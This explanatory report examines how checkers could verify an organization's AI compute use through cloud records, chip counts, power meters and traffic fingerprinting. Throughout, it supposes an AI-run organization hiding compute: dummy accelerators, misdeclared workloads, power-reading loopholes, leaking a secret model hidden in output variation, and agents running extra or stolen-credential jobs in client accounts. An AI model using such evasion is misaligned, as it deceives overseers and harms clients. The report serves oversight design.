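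One site can contain both rented and owner-used machines. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, and the users are Anthropic, SpaceXAI itself and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. SpaceXAI can confirm Anthropic's share as an outsider, but it can't do the same for its own share. Anthropic is the only company on both State of AI's list of renters and Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, behind an Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle.

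Anthropic rents most of its compute today but plans to depend less on the big clouds. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and puts them in dedicated data centers that other companies run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The first of these data centers opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In August, Macquarie (2026) announced that its asset-management arm and the investor GIC would set up a company, Theseus Infrastructure, to build, operate and lease data centers to Anthropic.

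OpenAI may move in the same direction. In early December 2026, it was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of chips of its own design in a building leased from SB Energy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026).

### Who still holds records

Under these plans, the developers would leave the cloud but would not own everything they use, and that difference matters a lot to anyone checking their reported compute use.

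| Arrangement | Records that outsiders hold |
|---|---|
| Rented from a cloud | Invoices, allocation log, power and network readings |
| Leased chips in a building that someone else runs | The leasing company's list of chips, plus the operator's power, cooling and access records |
| Owned chips in a rented building | The vendor's sales records, plus the same operator records |
| Owned chips in an owned building | The vendor's sales records, the utility's meter and fuel deliveries |

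A company that leases out chips has a good reason to know how many there are and where they are, because it can repossess and sell them if the customer stops paying. Its list may be more current than the vendor's, which records only the original sale. But neither the leasing company nor the building operator needs to know when the chips ran or what they computed. An operator like Theseus also depends on one main tenant, as some small cloud providers do.

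When the organization owns the whole building, even the power readings for each rack belong to it. So the checker has to get inside or rely on what enters and leaves the property.

### Counting the chips

Suppose the organization in the two-cloud example also owns 2,000 accelerators in its own building. If the checker can confirm that number, the organization can't have used more than 4.32 million accelerator-hours there in a 90-day quarter. That ceiling is nearly ten times the 0.44 million unexplained hours the checker was willing to accept. If the organization reports using 2 million hours, the checker can't tell from the count whether it also used the other 2.32 million.

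The count starts with the vendor's sales records and the chips' serial numbers, followed by a check that the chips are where they should be. Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to do this for exported chips:

| Method | What happens | Rated effectiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor traces a random sample of chips through contracts and shipping papers | Low | To some extent |
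| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers in the building with an inventory | High | Yes |
| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera and follow the auditor's unpredictable instructions | Medium | To some extent |
| Random return request | The owner must ship chosen chips to an inspector within a day or two | High | No |
| Signal timing | Trusted servers estimate a chip's location from how fast it replies | High | No |

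The two authors selected only methods that could start within about a year. They would save inspections for high-risk cases because the staff time makes them expensive. Signal timing locates a chip but doesn't measure its use, and it works only once the chip is running on a network. It would cost less than $1 million to develop, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

Before an inspection, the company sends an inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the people who will show the inspectors around. A checker looking for hidden compute should also search for equipment that isn't in the inventory, since leaving machines off the list is the easiest way to understate capacity.

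The Super Micro case shows how somebody might use replica servers to fake a count. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China by the time of the inspection, and one defendant posed there as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The defendants include an executive and another senior employee.

An AI-run organization could use the same trick to hide compute, though it would need people to move the equipment. It could put 200 dummy accelerators in the declared building and run the real ones elsewhere. The count would match the vendor's records, and the organization could truthfully report that the 200 accelerators in the building did no work.

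Inspectors could expose the dummies by running a short test job, but not by reading labels. At eight per server, 2,000 accelerators fill 250 servers. If 25 of those were dummies, testing 25 servers at random would find at least one dummy about 94% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend checking that the people who meet the inspectors are the ones the company named in advance.

Return requests would avoid the need for a visit because the owner would ship the chosen chips to a place such as a US embassy, where trained staff would look for replicas and swapped serial numbers. However, the US export-control agency would first have to create a registry of who owns which chip.

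### Reading the power meters

Power readings, unlike a count of the machines, give some evidence of how hard the machines worked. A checker can start with the utility's meter, but a large site may generate some of its own electricity. According to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026), Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, which should become available over the next two years. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so a checker who read only the Memphis utility's meter could miss a lot of its electricity.

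A sealed meter on the cables that feed the racks is better, wherever the power comes from. If the organization won't allow one, fuel bills put an upper limit on how much electricity the generators could have produced. Anthropic has agreed to cover the fuel costs of some planned on-site gas plants, according to Global Data Center Hub, so someone will have to track the fuel.

Satellite images are a last resort. Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in them, and says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 200 megawatts, the true value could easily be 150 or 270.

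Power is also a poor guide to computation when the checker doesn't know which chips a building contains. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that on November 6, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its estimate of the chip mix. Its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

### How much work a power reading can miss

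The same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation, even with a perfect meter and a known chip. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much the computation could vary, assuming that the operator is trying to cheat.

They divide a chip's energy use into overhead, such as the power it draws when idle, and the energy it uses for each operation. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, and by a factor of nearly two with the values being multiplied, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. An operator can do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the checker assume that the work took more energy, and use the difference for other work.

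The researchers use β (beta) for the largest hidden computation that the power reading can't exclude, as a share of the most the machine could have done in its declared number format. If β is 0.5, the hidden work could equal half the machine's full capacity. When energy is the only limit, the formula is:

β = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_hidden × C_max)

- h is the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity. More declared work provides more cover.
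- r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that one declared operation might take. The operator can divert the difference.
- r_hidden is the least energy that one hidden operation can take. The lower it is, the more hidden work the diverted energy pays for.
- ΔE₀ is the checker's uncertainty about the overhead energy, which the operator can also exploit.
- C_max is the most operations the machine could perform over the whole period in the declared format.

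Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. That gives a separate limit of (1 − h) × γ, where γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's. The true bound is the smaller of the two limits.

For declared 16-bit work on the A100, the team measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden 8-bit work took as little as 0.51, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. The worst case comes when the declared work fills 42% of the machine's capacity:

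- Diverted energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 0.90
- Overhead: 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion operations per second) = 0.26
- Total from energy: 1.16
- Limit from free time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The 2 is there because the A100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Utilization of 42% is ordinary for a training run, so an operator could reach the worst case without doing anything unusual.

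A real operator might never manage to hide that much, because the bound assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at once. To see what was achievable, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. One job did only the declared work, using numbers that take a lot of energy to process. The other did the same amount of declared work with numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. It hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

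A checker who knows more can lower the bound. Each row in this table keeps the conditions above it and adds another:

| Condition | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work really ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The checker re-runs that work to measure its energy use | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations take at least as much energy as those in two AI workloads that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead can't be as low as a cold chip's | 0.059 |

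Re-running the work helps this much only if the checker knows the chip's clock speed, because the chip's voltage, and therefore its energy per operation, changes with clock speed. According to the paper, no method for confirming the clock speed is ready to deploy. Without one, β stays at about 1, so the 0.059 is a target for future research.

Applied to the organization's 2,000 accelerators over 90 days, the three main results look like this:

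| Result | β | Hidden accelerator-hours, at full speed | Operations, if the chips are A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.16 | 5.0 million | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| Achieved in the test | 0.41 | 1.8 million | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Tightest conditions | 0.059 | 0.25 million | 2.9 × 10^23 |

The earlier limit of 0.44 million hours assumed 40% utilization, so these hours aren't directly comparable with it. In operations, that limit was 1.25 × 10^24 per quarter, which is half of 10^25 divided over four quarters. The amount hidden in the test exceeds it, and the worst case is more than four times as large. Only the tightest conditions would satisfy the checker.

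The multiplication is only an illustration, because the paper has no formula for a whole building. All the measurements come from A100s, and the main ones from a single card. Three other A100s gave results within 2–3%, but newer chips could behave differently. If the same shares held for H100s, the hidden compute would be about three times as large, and the worst case would pass 10^25 operations in one quarter. The energy readings come from the chip's own counter. A meter outside the machine would include cooling and power-conversion losses, which would add uncertainty.

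For an AI-run organization, the weakest assumption may be that the declared work really ran. If the organization says it spent the quarter serving customers but trained a model instead, nobody could tell from the meter's energy total. The sensor Kimpson tested on an H200 addresses this problem by checking what kind of work ran, but it doesn't measure how much.

Power meters are still worth having because they can expose large discrepancies, such as a building that draws 3 megawatts when its declared machines can use only 2. Kimpson and colleagues think operators could add them to existing data centers.

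### Recording the traffic in and out

A checker could also record the data that crosses the site's boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device for this, which would work as follows:

1. The device sits on every data cable between the machines and the outside world. It computes a short fingerprint of each batch of traffic.
2. The checker receives only the fingerprints. The organization stores the data itself.
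3. Later, the checker picks some fingerprints at random and asks the organization for the matching data.
4. A separate secure facility re-runs the declared jobs to see whether they produce the same output. The checker never sees the data.

With 3,200 random checks, the checker would have a 96% chance of catching an organization that misreported 0.1% of its records. Splitters in the optical cables let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a chip the other supplied. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic and evens out its timing, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in either.

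This method mainly limits what can leave the building, such as the finished model from a secret training run. It limits hidden computation only indirectly. If the re-run jobs account for nearly all of the machines' capacity, little was left for anything else, but that argument is weak for machines that were often idle.

Some information could still get out. A language model's output can vary slightly between runs, and an operator could use those variations to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. The paper calculates that 200,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed could leak a terabyte, enough for a very large model, in under three days. At the same rate per chip, 2,000 accelerators would need about 230 days to leak a terabyte, but only about nine days to leak a 20-billion-parameter model of about 40 gigabytes. Making the output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some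 AI systems can already do that under fixed conditions.

An AI-run organization could keep its secret model on the same machines and use it to help run the business, instead of moving it elsewhere. Re-running the declared jobs should expose long texts that the secret model wrote, but it might miss a hint about which of two offers to accept, because that hint takes only one bit.

For 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates that hard drives for a year of traffic would cost at most €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. At the same rate, drives for 2,000 GPUs would cost about €450,000. The design is less ready than inspections or meters. Its parts exist, and stock exchanges already use similar recording equipment, but nobody has built and tested the whole device. The researchers expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. Somebody would also have to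 monitor the building for other cables or radio links.

### Compute outside the bills and inventories

Counting, metering and recording all require the checker to know that the building exists. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on visiting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the inspectors' agency later began using a much broader range of information about each country. A compute checker should do the same and look for purchases of chips, cooling equipment and generators that don't belong to any declared site.

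Epoch mostly tracks data centers of about 100 megawatts or more, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. Including servers and cooling, 2,000 H100s might need 3 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial area. Outsiders sometimes have to guess who owns or uses even very large sites. Epoch projects that one in Cedar Rapids will hold more than 2 million H100-equivalents, but marks both its owner and its user as "Meta (speculative)."

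The organization may also hold its machines through another company. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, a financing company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, and the details are spread across the filings of four other companies. There is nothing improper about this, but a checker who searched a vendor's sales list for "Anthropic" wouldn't find those chips. The checker should also search for companies that lease equipment to the organization, and ask those companies' lenders what they financed.

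Compute that someone else pays for is even harder to trace. AI agents often work inside a client's cloud account with permission and could run extra jobs there. If the organization had 400 clients and its agents used 1,100 extra accelerator-hours on each account, the total would be 0.44 million hours, which is the checker's entire tolerance. At $2 an hour, each client would pay an extra $2,200 over the quarter, which a large company might not notice. Agents could also use stolen passwords to run jobs in other accounts.

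None of this would appear in the organization's bills or in a count of its chips. The clients have invoices, though, and an unexpected charge gives them a reason to investigate. The checker could ask a sample of clients to compare the jobs on their accounts with the work they ordered. The organization's contracts could also require its agents to use a separate, labeled login at each client, so that the client's provider can total the agents' compute use.

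### Whether cloud checks would push organizations to buy

If renting hardware brings close scrutiny and owning it doesn't, some organizations may decide to own. None of the research above measures the size of this effect, but developers already dislike how much their cloud providers can learn. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, according to Forlini. Its concern is competitors rather than regulators, and it also expects its own arrangements to be cheaper in the long run, so big developers would probably move some of their computing out of the cloud even if nobody checked their cloud bills.

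For a smaller organization, price matters more. Epoch puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 2,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $64 million, while renting them at $2 an hour each costs about $8.6 million a quarter. Buying costs as much as nearly two years of rent, before electricity and staff. An organization that needs the machines for longer than that might buy them, but one that wants a single secret training run probably wouldn't, unless it expected a lot from the result.

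Moving also takes time and leaves evidence. According to Hong, Anthropic warns in its filing that transformers, turbines and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain. An organization that starts buying chips and leasing land gives the checker months of warning. Leasing chips in an existing building is faster, and most of the displaced computing would probably go there, at least at first. The checker would lose the allocation log but still have the operator's power and access records.

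Even a small shift to owned hardware could matter, because the organizations that moved to avoid scrutiny would be the ones a checker most wants to examine. The best response is to base the duty to report on how much compute an organization controls, whether it rents, leases or owns it. The human owners can apply the same rule by requiring a person to approve any purchase or lease of accelerators, and by making approval conditional on an inspection and a sealed power meter.
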